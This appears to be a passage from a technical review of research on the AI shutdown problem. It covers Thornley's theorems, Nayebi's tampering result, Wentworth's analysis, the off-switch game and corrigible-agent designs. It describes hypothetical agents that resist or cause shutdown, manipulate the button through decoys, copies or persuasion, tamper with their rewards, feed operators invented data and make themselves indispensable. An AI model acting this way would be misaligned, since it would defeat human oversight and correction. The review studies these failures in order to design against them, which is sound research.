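The agent would give up 50 facts at step 1 to avoid shutting down at step 2. A less patient agent, which wants more than ten later facts for each fact it gives up now, would sacrifice only 10. A perfectly patient one would sacrifice 100.

The general proof considers whether a patient agent would rather carry on or shut down at some later step. If it likes carrying on at least as much as shutting down, it likes carrying on even more when a small sacrifice now brings a larger gain later, so it would make that sacrifice rather than shut down. If it prefers shutting down, it also prefers that to carrying on with a little more now and much less later, so it would give up the extra amount now to shut down. A patient agent would therefore always give something up to carry on or to shut down. The more patient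 the agent, the larger the sacrifice it would make, and Thornley describes the result as a trade-off between patience and willingness to shut down.

Like the Second Theorem, this theorem is about how the agent ranks trajectories, and it includes no action that uses up resources. The agent will spend resources on the button only if a suitable trade is available, such as blocking a press with the effort that 50 facts would have taken. Thornley uses the word "suggests" when moving from the ranking to this behavior.

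### Using the theorems to guide a search

Thornley proposes judging the theorems by how well they guide the search for solutions. A powerful agent that can be trusted not to interfere with its shutdown button must violate at least one of the conditions. Researchers can therefore ask, for each condition, whether they could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. Thornley calls this work "constructive decision theory", the study of how people want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that do. Thorstad notes that philosophers dispute whether rationality requires several of the conditions, including Transitivity and Backward Induction. Those disputes matter less here, because an agent that satisfies the conditions is a problem whether or not rationality requires them.

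| Condition | Thornley's verdict |
|---|---|
| Backward Induction | An agent that didn't think even one step ahead would hardly be useful |
| Better Chances | Minimally sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it |
| Transitivity; Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | A useful agent could perhaps violate these, but it is hard to see how that would keep it shutdownable |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | A natural candidate, but at most part of a solution |
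| Option Set Independence | Utility indifference violates it and shows some promise, but has the faults that Soares and colleagues found |
| Completeness | Open, and the subject of Thornley's further work on agents with preferential gaps |
| Patience | Impatience looks promising, but every degree of it costs usefulness |

Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence because the compensation for a button press depends on what the agent could otherwise have achieved. Adding a better option raises the value of shutting down, which can change how shutdown compares with an option that was already available.

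The most intuitive entry in the table is an aversion to manipulating the button. Engineers could reward an agent for letting humans reach the button and penalise it for blocking them. Thornley doubts that anyone could become confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it saw in training, and could still build a decoy button, argue people out of pressing the real one, or make copies of itself that ignore it. Such narrow learning is more likely because no simple formula separates manipulation from other conduct. The aversion might also be too weak to hold against an opportunity much larger than any in training. The Third Theorem adds to both worries, because a patient agent may give up a good deal to find a new method or to overcome its aversion.

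Thornley's "cursory look" finds no condition for which the answer to both questions is a clear yes. The theorems can still be used to check claims of safety because, as Thornley points out, engineers can be no more confident that an agent won't manipulate its button than they are that it violates at least one condition. If they are 70% sure that their agent has a preferential gap, and sure that it meets every other condition, they can be at most 70% sure that it will leave the button alone.

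That figure is only an upper limit, because an agent might violate a condition by having intransitive preferences about matters unrelated to shutdown, which wouldn't make it safer. The limit also depends on the informal steps. An agent could meet every condition and still do no harm if it never had both a preference about the button and a chance to act on it. Thornley excludes some of these cases by considering only agents powerful enough to interfere, and the Second Theorem makes others look unlikely, but neither rules them all out.

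### Making the score depend on the instruction

Thornley claims that agents meeting certain conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Later papers have sometimes stated the result more strongly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), for example, says Thornley proved that it is "impossible to design AI agents that are both shutdownable and useful".

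Their own theorem is narrower and more exact. They assume that preferences about the task are independent of preferences about shutting down, so the machine's total score is a task score plus a shutdown score. They require the machine never to block a shutdown after an instruction to shut down, and never to shut down after an instruction to stay on. They prove that a machine can meet both requirements, whatever the tasks, if and only if the shutdown score depends on the human's instruction.

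One such score gives the machine a bonus for complying. If the task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough, because no task result can make up for losing the bonus. With three tasks worth up to 30 in total, a bonus of 11 is too small. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, so Benavoli and colleagues rank compliance strictly above task performance instead of adding the two.

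This doesn't get around the First Theorem, because their machine chooses after the instruction has arrived. Suppose the machine gets a bonus of 11 for obeying, and its task is worth 10 if it stays on and nothing if it shuts down. It scores 21 if told to stay on and 11 if told to shut down, so before the instruction arrives, it prefers to be told to stay on. If it meets Thornley's six conditions and can influence which instruction arrives, it will do so. The bonus makes the machine obedient but leaves it with a reason to interfere beforehand, much like the fixed payoffs that Soares and colleagues analysed.

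### Nayebi's no-go proposition

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reaches a more sweeping conclusion. Proposition 1 holds that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across a certain class of environments. These environments are partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts step by step, sees only part of the state of the world, and collects a numerical reward at each step. It maximises the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. Every environment in the class has three special features:

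- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, after which every reward is a constant more than twice as large as any the agent could otherwise earn;
- catastrophic states, which humans regard as bad but which carry a positive reward.

Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, tampering fixes them at 2.1, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Ordinary work is then worth at most 10 in total, tampering is worth 21, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent tampers whenever it can, and it declines to shut down if it expects any positive reward from continuing. To show that it will also seek out catastrophe, the proof adds to the environment a high-reward state that the agent can reach only by passing through a catastrophic one. Nayebi concludes that the agent violates the second and fifth desiderata, and extends the argument to environments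 that depend on their whole history.

The catastrophe argument depends most on the words "across the class", because they allow the proof to use a specially modified environment. A reward function that leads to disaster in that environment might never do so where the agent actually operates. The argument also requires tampering to be unavailable, since the lucrative state gives only half as much reward as tampering does.

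The tampering argument works in every environment in the class, but only because the class is defined so that the agent can always get more than twice as much reward by replacing the rewards the designer chose. The argument also assumes that the agent values the replacement rewards as fully as the originals. An agent that judged tampering by its current reward function would see no gain in it. The other two features also restrict the designer, who cannot reward shutting down or penalize catastrophe.

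The model also has no separate button and no human who gives an instruction. Shutting down is one of the agent's actions, and an agent that does not shut down unprompted is behaving as the third desideratum requires. The proposition is therefore better evidence about tampering than about shutdown.

The proposition also does not show that maximising a single number is the problem. In the same paper's positive theorem, the assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, which is itself a single number, although the paper presents these layered rewards as a way around the proposition. The two results are consistent because they concern different environments and different rewards. A more general reading of the proposition would be hard to reconcile with *Corrigibility Transformation*, whose construction meets most of the desiderata and applies to any goal.

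### Wentworth's account of the difficulty

The theorems could be correct and still misidentify the source of the difficulty. John Wentworth's forum post *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* provides a check by starting from the behaviour people want and working back to the preferences it reveals. Suppose nobody presses the button in outcomes A1 and A2, A2 is better than A1, and somebody presses it in outcome B. A useful agent will spend resources to move from A1 to A2, and if it is also safe, it won't spend any to move between B and either of them, in either direction. It can't be indifferent between B and both of them, since it would then be indifferent between A1 and A2. Its revealed preferences must therefore contain a gap, meaning a pair of outcomes where it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

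This reverses Thornley's Second Theorem, which shows that agents without gaps will have many preferences about the button. Wentworth shows that an agent without such preferences must have gaps. Thornley commented on the post that this point was "exactly right" and that the Second Theorem was an attempt to say something similar. Both arguments assume Transitivity, and Wentworth calls dropping it instead of Completeness "much wilder territory". The agreement between Thornley and Wentworth is a good reason to examine Completeness most closely.

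Wentworth then describes a difficulty that the three theorems do not cover. An agent with a gap may find a way to act as though the gap were closed. If 30 of 100 possible situations would end in A1, 20 in A2 and 50 in B, the agent can commit in advance to causing a press in 20 of the A1 cases and preventing one in 20 of the B cases, which then end in A2. This leaves 10 cases of A1, 40 of A2 and 50 of B. The agent prefers this result, and the overall probability of a press hasn't changed. But the agent has decided when the presses happen, and the button exists so that humans can decide that. The arm that pressed the button on tails worked in much the same way.

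In the comments, Thornley was optimistic that a suitable design could avoid this, assuming that an agent always has to give up something to resist shutdown. Another reader replied that it might give up nothing. An agent might have spare capacity with no better use, or might need fewer resources to invent data for its operators than to collect real data.

A different reader of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* questioned whether the problem makes sense. An AI whose goal is to make money for its owner might persuade the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. It may be doing its job, or it may be bribing its owner to leave it switched on. Thornley's First Theorem avoids this question by stipulating three actions that affect only the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, whereas most real actions affect many things. One commenter suggested looking inside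 the AI to see whether it had considered the effect on the button and counted it as an advantage. The reader who gave the example doubted that this would settle the matter, since a revolutionary can end up in power without consciously seeking it.

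## Exhibiting a model in which deference is optimal: the off-switch game

Whereas Thornley and Wentworth start from an agent's preferences and work out what problems they cause, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from an unproductive argument. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell recalled that when Stuart Russell gave talks about the dangers of AI, listeners kept replying that people could simply turn a dangerous system off. The group thought the flaw in this reply was obvious, but many researchers did not see it. In *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell's slides for a 2016 talk, a fictional sceptic called "Sarah" makes the same reply.

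The group answered with a model in which either side could turn out to be right.

The slides begin with a robot whose ordinary reward function assigns one fixed reward to finishing its task and another to shutting down. If the robot leaves the switch alone, a human shuts it down with some fixed probability, so its expected reward is a weighted average of the two. That average can't exceed the larger reward, so the robot does better by disabling the switch if finishing is worth more, and by shutting itself down if shutdown is worth more. Hadfield-Menell concludes that almost any reward function makes this robot "either useless or dangerous". The designer includes a switch because she doesn't yet know which outcome she will prefer, but with a fixed reward function she has to decide in advance.

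### The moves and the payoffs

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. If U is positive, she would like the robot to go ahead, and if U is negative, she would rather switch it off. She knows U, but she can't write down her preferences for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's payoff is the same as hers. It moves first and has three options:

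- Act: it goes ahead without giving her a say, for example by disabling the switch.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Wait: it tells her what it plans to do, and she either presses the switch or lets it proceed.

| Robot's move | Payoff if she would press | Payoff if she would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action worth U proceed. The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

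Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive, the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch or by switching itself off, which roughly corresponds to the second and third desiderata. If Δ is negative, the robot acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

Filan asked why the robot gets to choose, since most people imagine the human simply pressing the switch. Hadfield-Menell replied that the aim was to measure the robot's incentive to escape oversight, so the model has to include an option without oversight.

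### Why a rational human is worth waiting for

Theorem 1 assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action proceed when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. The proof compares waiting with the alternatives in each case:

- When U is positive, waiting yields U. This equals the payoff from acting and beats switching off.
- When U is negative, waiting yields 0. This equals the payoff from switching off and beats acting.

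Waiting therefore matches the better alternative in both cases, and the robot doesn't have to know which case it is in. Waiting beats acting by the expected harm the human prevents, and it beats switching off by the expected benefit she allows. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly best.

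Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The incentive to wait is 6 − 2 = 4, which is the expected harm the human prevents. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good also waits, but it expects 9.9 from waiting and 9.8 from acting, so its incentive is only 0.1. The game deducts nothing from the payoff for delay or for the human's time. If waiting reduced the payoff by more than 0.1, this robot would act.

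Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to a standard theorem about the value of information, and Russell (2017) draws the same comparison in workshop slides. The theorem holds that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that can decide how to use it. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

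This also explains why the robot's uncertainty matters. In a standard model of sequential decisions, if an agent is unsure of its reward function and can never learn more about it, the agent can replace the possible functions with their average and behave exactly as before. In the example, the robot would treat the action as worth 2 for certain, so waiting would yield 2, the same as acting. The entire incentive of 4 comes from what the robot expects to learn.

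Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only if the robot doubts whether its action is good at all. A robot that doesn't know whether its action is worth 10 or 20 can learn nothing from the human that would change its decision, so its Δ is 0.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Waiting then yields:

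0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting only if e is below 0.4. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is probably good, it defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is 99% confident, it defers only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. Confidence therefore weakens deference by reducing both the incentive to wait and the human error the robot will tolerate.

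In the extreme case, the robot is certain of U. If it knows that its action is worth 10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of human error makes it act. By Corollary 1, waiting is optimal for a certain robot if and only if the human is rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative. (The formula printed in the proof swaps its two cases, but the corollary is correct.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a robot that knows exactly what it is supposed to do should guard against human mistakes. They add in a footnote that knowing someone's utility function does not make an off switch redundant. The human may know some fact that the robot lacks, and the robot could then choose something she knows to be disastrous.

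#### A human modelled as chance

The result also depends on modeling the human as someone who makes choices. Suppose instead that the switch operates at random, letting the robot proceed with probability q whatever the action is worth. In the example, waiting then yields 2q, which is less than the 2 from acting unless q is 1. As in the slides, waiting gives a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and switching off, so the robot never strictly prefers to defer.

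Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with Soares and colleagues' results on indifference, where designers could at best build an agent that did not care about the switch. In both models, a press gives the agent no evidence that its goal was wrong. The comparison is otherwise loose, because the lightning model does not compensate the agent for a press, as utility indifference does.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the two models are very similar but assume different things about the agent's beliefs, since the agent in the 2015 model cannot learn more about utility. Filan objected that a robot that keeps learning from a person will eventually learn everything her behaviour can teach it, and will then be in the same position as the 2015 agent. Hadfield-Menell answered that people's preferences may drift, so there may always be more to learn; that a robot that had resolved its uncertainty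 through correct inference would arguably not need an off switch; and that it is probably a mistake to build systems that end up as fully rational agents. The second answer depends on correct inference, which nothing in the game ensures.

#### A human who is noisily rational

A constant error rate is unrealistic, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a "noisily rational" human, who lets an action proceed with probability

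π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows, her choice approaches a coin toss. At β = 10, she allows an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth 50 more than 99% of the time.

Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It holds for any smooth π, including this one:

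Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The last term is the robot's expected loss if those corrections came at random. In the other term, π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, so E[π′(U)] roughly measures how well her choices track her interests. If she is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, this term is zero or negative, and the robot has no strict incentive to wait.

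With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, Δ is about 3.1 for a rational human, 1.1 for a human with β = 10, and −1 for one who decides by coin toss. Nearly all of the drop in Δ comes from the term that measures how informative the human is.

The 2016 slides also consider a human who is consistent but misjudges her own preferences. If she blocks every action worth less than 5, Δ falls only from 3.1 to about 2.6. The robot can tolerate a moderate bias because her choices still reveal a lot about U.

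#### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limits of deference with a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that a responsible car would not offer this passenger a prominent button for stopping it. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler cannot judge its driving. In the model, μ is positive, σ is small and β is large, so Δ is negative and the car keeps driving.

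A car that denies its passenger the off switch fails the five desiderata if that passenger has the authority to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the same behaviour as a success when the passenger is a toddler, because the car is right to ignore the toddler. In their model, deference is optimal only towards people whose decisions are worth deferring to, and the robot decides who those people are.

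Filan was uneasy about this in the interview, and called it "calculated deference". A robot that weighs each shutdown command may be wrong about what people want, and some mistakes can't be undone. Hadfield-Menell replied that the right policy depends on how well the designers have identified the considerations that matter. Calculated deference gives better results if they have done this well, as they perhaps have for self-driving cars. But if they have missed something important, the robot can become confidently wrong, so it should simply obey, at least for a long initial period.

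### What extra deference costs

Since uncertainty makes the robot defer, a designer could try to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this by modeling a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. The designer knows how preferences vary across the population, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of what the action is worth to her. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat these estimates as less reliable than they are.

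This does strengthen the incentive to wait, but the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches what correct reasoning from the evidence would produce. More uncertainty than that makes the robot more deferential but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots with one, four and eight options and found that usefulness falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

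Suppose a robot can offer a customer one drink, worth 10 if it is the one she wants and −10 if it isn't. All drinks are equally popular, and the customer gives a hint that is right 90% of the time. If the robot waits for her answer, it loses nothing by offering the wrong drink, because she refuses it.

| Robot | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks, trusts the hint | 9 | 1 |
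| Two drinks, ignores the hint | 5 | 5 |
| Eight drinks, trusts the hint | 9 | 1 |
| Eight drinks, ignores the hint | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With two drinks, ignoring the hint raises the incentive by 4 and lowers the value by 4. With eight, it raises the incentive by only 0.25 and lowers the value by 7.75, because the robot rarely guesses the right drink and an off switch only stops bad actions without helping the robot find good ones.

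When the human is rational and waiting loses no value, a robot with accurate beliefs loses nothing by deferring. Deference reduces value when a designer wants more of it than accurate beliefs would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' conclusion that a system that lets people turn it off will probably create less value is therefore a little too broad. Their advice to designers, that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, is better supported.

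### How far "equilibrium" is the right word

Theorem 1 gives only the robot's best response to a fixed human policy, but the two policies also form a Nash equilibrium. The human shares the robot's payoff, so pressing the switch exactly when U is negative is her best response to a robot that waits.

Deference isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose the human plans to press the switch every time. In the first numerical example, the robot would get 0 from waiting and 2 from acting, so it acts. The human then never gets a turn, so she can't gain by changing her plan. Game theorists usually discard equilibria of this kind because they depend on a plan that the player wouldn't carry out if her turn came. Still, the theorem requires the robot to expect the human to behave sensibly, which the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee.

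When the human makes mistakes, her policy isn't a best response to anything, so there is no equilibrium in the ordinary sense. For this reason, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, describe the original analysis as "not fully game-theoretic". They instead treat an error-prone human as a rational player with random preferences, who maximises U with some probability and −U otherwise. Because she has only two options, the wrong choice under U is the best choice under −U.

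The robot may be in any of four games, depending on whether the action is good or bad and whether the human is rational or "anti-rational". Its interests match the human's when she is rational and are directly opposed to hers when she is anti-rational. Waiting is part of a Nash equilibrium only when the human is rational, and it then ties with acting if the action is good, or with switching off if the action is bad. A robot that knew which game it was playing would therefore never strictly prefer to wait. Its reason to wait comes from having to make a single choice for all four games without knowing which one it is in.

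To find that choice, Wängberg and colleagues average over the four games. They need only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human is rational in each of those cases. The expected value of waiting is

P(good) × P(she allows it, if good) × (average value if good) + P(bad) × P(she allows it, if bad) × (average value if bad)

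The theorem's last term is misprinted, but the proof gives it correctly. The robot should act without asking if the benefit it expects the human to block is greater than the harm it expects her to prevent, and if acting is also better than switching off.

The formula allows for humans who make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In the original example, waiting is worth 4.2 with an anxious human who blocks 30% of good actions but never allows a bad one, and 4.8 with a lax human who allows 30% of bad actions but never blocks a good one. Both values are higher than the 2 from acting.

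Wängberg and colleagues present their method as more general than the original, and it does remove Theorem 2's assumption of a normal distribution, which they consider unrealistic. But the original formula for Δ already works for any belief and any human policy, and the robot's best action is always the same under both methods. Treating the human as a rational player makes the label "game-theoretic" more accurate but adds no new reason to defer.

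### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game. In assistance games, a human and a machine share one payoff, the human's, and the machine has to learn what it is by interacting with her. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their coauthors introduced the basic version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in 2016. CIRL adds a second player to the standard model of sequential decisions. Both players see the state of the world, but only the human sees the parameter that determines the rewards.

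CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell explained the difference between the two to Filan with a morning routine. A robot that learned someone's rewards and adopted them as its own would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A CIRL robot would have her coffee ready while she washed her face. In CIRL, the person also knows that the robot is learning from her, so she may change her behaviour to teach it.

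This makes equilibria harder to interpret. Filan asked how people should use equilibrium analysis in CIRL, and Hadfield-Menell answered, "Carefully." In one equilibrium, the human types out her reward function in some code and the robot does everything else. A code can convey a lot, but if the two players understand it even slightly differently, the robot may minimise what she wanted to maximise. The robot learns less by watching her, but this method is more robust because it relies only on people tending to do what they want. An equilibrium can therefore be optimal in the model and still be dangerous to build. Hadfield-Menell thinks the analysis is most useful for finding limits. If even the best pair of strategies leaves the robot ignorant of something important, the two need more interaction before anyone deploys the robot.

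Hadfield-Menell later described two extensions of the framework, one in which the human has to discover her own preferences by trying things, and another in which the robot treats its written reward function as evidence about what the designer meant. Benavoli and colleagues modeled shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the human sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games. AssistanceZero works in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which answers some doubts about whether the approach is practical, but helping someone build in Minecraft doesn't test deference to an off switch.

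In 2021, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that designing a system of that time as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because existing inference methods could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in a system capable enough to be dangerous. Researchers could use the theory to identify targets and likely failures, but it gave them no method for reaching the targets.

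### What the authors claimed, and the limits they named

The paper's main claims are modest. It argues that machines are safer if they are uncertain about their objectives to the right degree, and that such machines are a promising subject for research. The 2016 slides summarise Theorem 1 as the claim that a rational human is sufficient for a robot to be "corrigible and functional". They also conclude that the robot remains corrigible only if its uncertainty grows with the human's tendency to err.

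Russell's summaries for wider audiences left out some of the conditions. The slides in Russell (2019) state that a robot with uncertainty about its objective "won't behave this way", meaning it won't disable its switch, and list as a theorem that the robot is "provably beneficial". But a robot that is uncertain whether its action is good will still bypass a human who makes too many mistakes. Theorem 1 also measures the benefit by the robot's own beliefs, so it guarantees only that the robot expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off.

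The same idea is central to Russell's book on controlling AI, *Human Compatible*, also published in 2019. According to a short summary of the book by The Roots of Progress, a machine designed to achieve human goals, and to be uncertain what they are, will ask questions, defer to people and let them shut it down. By 2022, Russell was proposing uncertainty about objectives as the basis of a new model for AI development that would make machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential".

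The paper did little to settle the original dispute. When Filan asked whether it had convinced people, Hadfield-Menell said, "Not really", mainly because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other concerns. But it did explain that the dispute had been hard to settle because the two sides were describing different parts of the same model. In that model, a robot with a fixed goal and an unreliable human has a reason to resist, as Omohundro and Russell had argued, while a robot that is unsure of its goal and has a reliable human does not, even though nobody has programmed it to be obedient.

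Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also list their model's simplifications. It has one human, one decision and one proposed action, which the human understands perfectly, and disabling the switch carries no penalty. They planned to study repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model, and they suggested looking for robots that behave well with many kinds of human.

In the first version of their paper, from November 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the link with the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead the human about her preferences. In the final version, they dropped this prediction and instead noted a limitation, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

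Suppose, in the first numerical example, that the human errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 5, and that the robot has another way to find out for certain whether its action is good. If it disables the switch, investigates and then acts only if the action is good, its expected payoff is 6. The robot is still uncertain at the start, still shares the human's payoff and would still rather wait for her than act at once, but it no longer has a reason to leave the switch enabled.

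*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are informative enough. It also cites Carey's finding that an agent with wrong beliefs about the human can remain incorrigible within the CIRL framework. *The Oversight Game* cites a later result that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

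## Designs proved to meet the desiderata under stated conditions

In the off-switch game, a robot defers only while it holds suitable beliefs about the human. Other researchers have tried to design agents that stay correctable without relying on such beliefs. They write down requirements, construct an agent, and prove that it meets the requirements under stated conditions. A proof that some design fails does not meet this standard, nor does a model in which deference happens to serve the robot's goals.

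The most outspoken advocate of such designs is Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven with a background in safety engineering. Holtman has complained that the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard, when it proved only that one approach didn't work. His reading of the theorems is fair, but the best answer to the myth would be a design that works. Holtman and four other groups have each proposed a design.

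### Holtman's car factory

Holtman's design in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* repairs utility indifference. The running example is an agent that manages a car factory. The agent can build ten cars per time step, earning 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People press a button at the end of the sixth step that means "stop making petrol cars", and from then on each petrol car earns the agent −2. The agent can also build one fewer car in a step to lobby for an earlier or later press.

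Holtman simulated a version of this agent that predicts its small world perfectly. If it had any power to lobby, it lobbied to delay the press. Raising the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, as expected from the 2015 results on fixed payoffs.

Holtman's correction term has the same two parts as the 2015 version, but the agent calculates it from the state of the world at the moment of the press:

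correction = value of carrying on under N − value of switching to S

Suppose the factory runs forever and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Petrol cars are worth 20 per step, or 200 in total, and electric cars are worth 10 per step, or 100 in total. The correction is the difference, 100, so if the button is pressed the agent gets 100 + 100 = 200, the same as if it isn't. By lobbying, the agent would make one fewer car and gain nothing. In the simulations, the corrected agent never lobbied, however much power it had.

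Like Armstrong's formula, which also took account of what had already happened, this removes the reward for pressing the button on bad news.

Holtman also models the agent's reward function as part of the world, where the agent or anyone else can alter it. If there is any chance of a press, the agent has a reason to protect even the part of the function that applies after the press. In the example, a successor that ignored the press and kept making petrol cars would score −200. The correction would still be 100, because it is based on the agent switching to electric cars, so the total would be −100 instead of 200.

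With only this correction, the agent neglects things it will need after the button is pressed. In one simulation, it could have saved its electric production from a later breakdown by giving up a single car, but it didn't. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent following S could not achieve some minimum score. The penalty serves a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it needs to shut down properly.

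The penalty also affects which subagents the agent builds. It made the agent choose a second petrol line that obeyed a stop signal over an equally expensive one that didn't, when the agent would otherwise have been indifferent. But a subagent that made only petrol engines would escape the penalty, because S counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman expects that advanced agents will want to be able to redirect their subagents anyway.

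The main proofs show that the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of S after a press, and exactly like a maximiser of N (with the added penalty) before one. They need three conditions:

- The agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and takes it.
- The rewards don't depend on which reward function the agent contains.
- Nothing else in the world reacts to which reward function the agent contains.

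Holtman found a new failure by dropping the last condition. The agent can build a device that wrecks electric car production if it detects a pure maximiser of S in charge. The device never goes off, because the real agent contains the combined function. But it makes switching to S look worthless, which raises the correction in the example from 100 to 200 and the value of a press from 200 to 300. In simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman gives a more complicated correction term that avoids this problem.

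The first condition can't hold in every world. Holtman's simulated agent gave up its correction term for a bribe of six petrol cars. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the agent's reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but a blackmailer could then extract two cars with a barely credible threat.

No theorem shows that the agent meets the desiderata against preventing or causing a button press. It meets them only if interfering with the button leaves it worse off. In the simulations, an agent that would lose 1% of a step's production by interfering left the button alone, while one that would gain 1% either pressed it or disabled it. Holtman leaves this problem to engineers. They could, for example, have the agent check for regular signed messages from an operations centre and treat their absence as a press, so that disabling the button would require cracking or stealing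 the signing key.

The design also makes the agent less efficient, because before the button press it plans as if no press were coming. In one simulation, just before the press, the agent stopped production to build a better petrol line that it never used.

### Separating obedience from safety

Holtman kept the 2015 list and added to it. Carey and Everitt replaced it with three conditions on how the agent and the human behave:

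- Obedience: if the human requested shutdown, the agent and its subagents would shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping the agent would be better than letting it continue.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

An agent is called "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Any such agent provably benefits the human. When continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop, and it does. She therefore does at least as well as she would if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse for her than the baseline.

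Obedience and vigilance are not enough without caution. Suppose an agent's plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −10 to the human, and shutting the agent down is worth 0. The human can tell whether the plan is good or bad, so she stops the bad one and gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 on average. Now suppose the agent first makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down is worth −20 to her. Even the bad plan is now better for her than shutdown, so she never asks the agent to shut down, although it would obey any request, and she gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average.

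An agent can also be safe without being obedient. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask, but still shuts down whenever that is better for them. It does no harm while the users' values stay the same, but they would be better off without it if they came to care only about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has both obedience and vigilance if and only if the human would do at least as well with it as without it under every change in her values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

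This definition drops some of the original requirements. When shutting down is harmless, an agent that immediately shuts down satisfies the definition, so the definition does not ensure usefulness. It also allows manipulation unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

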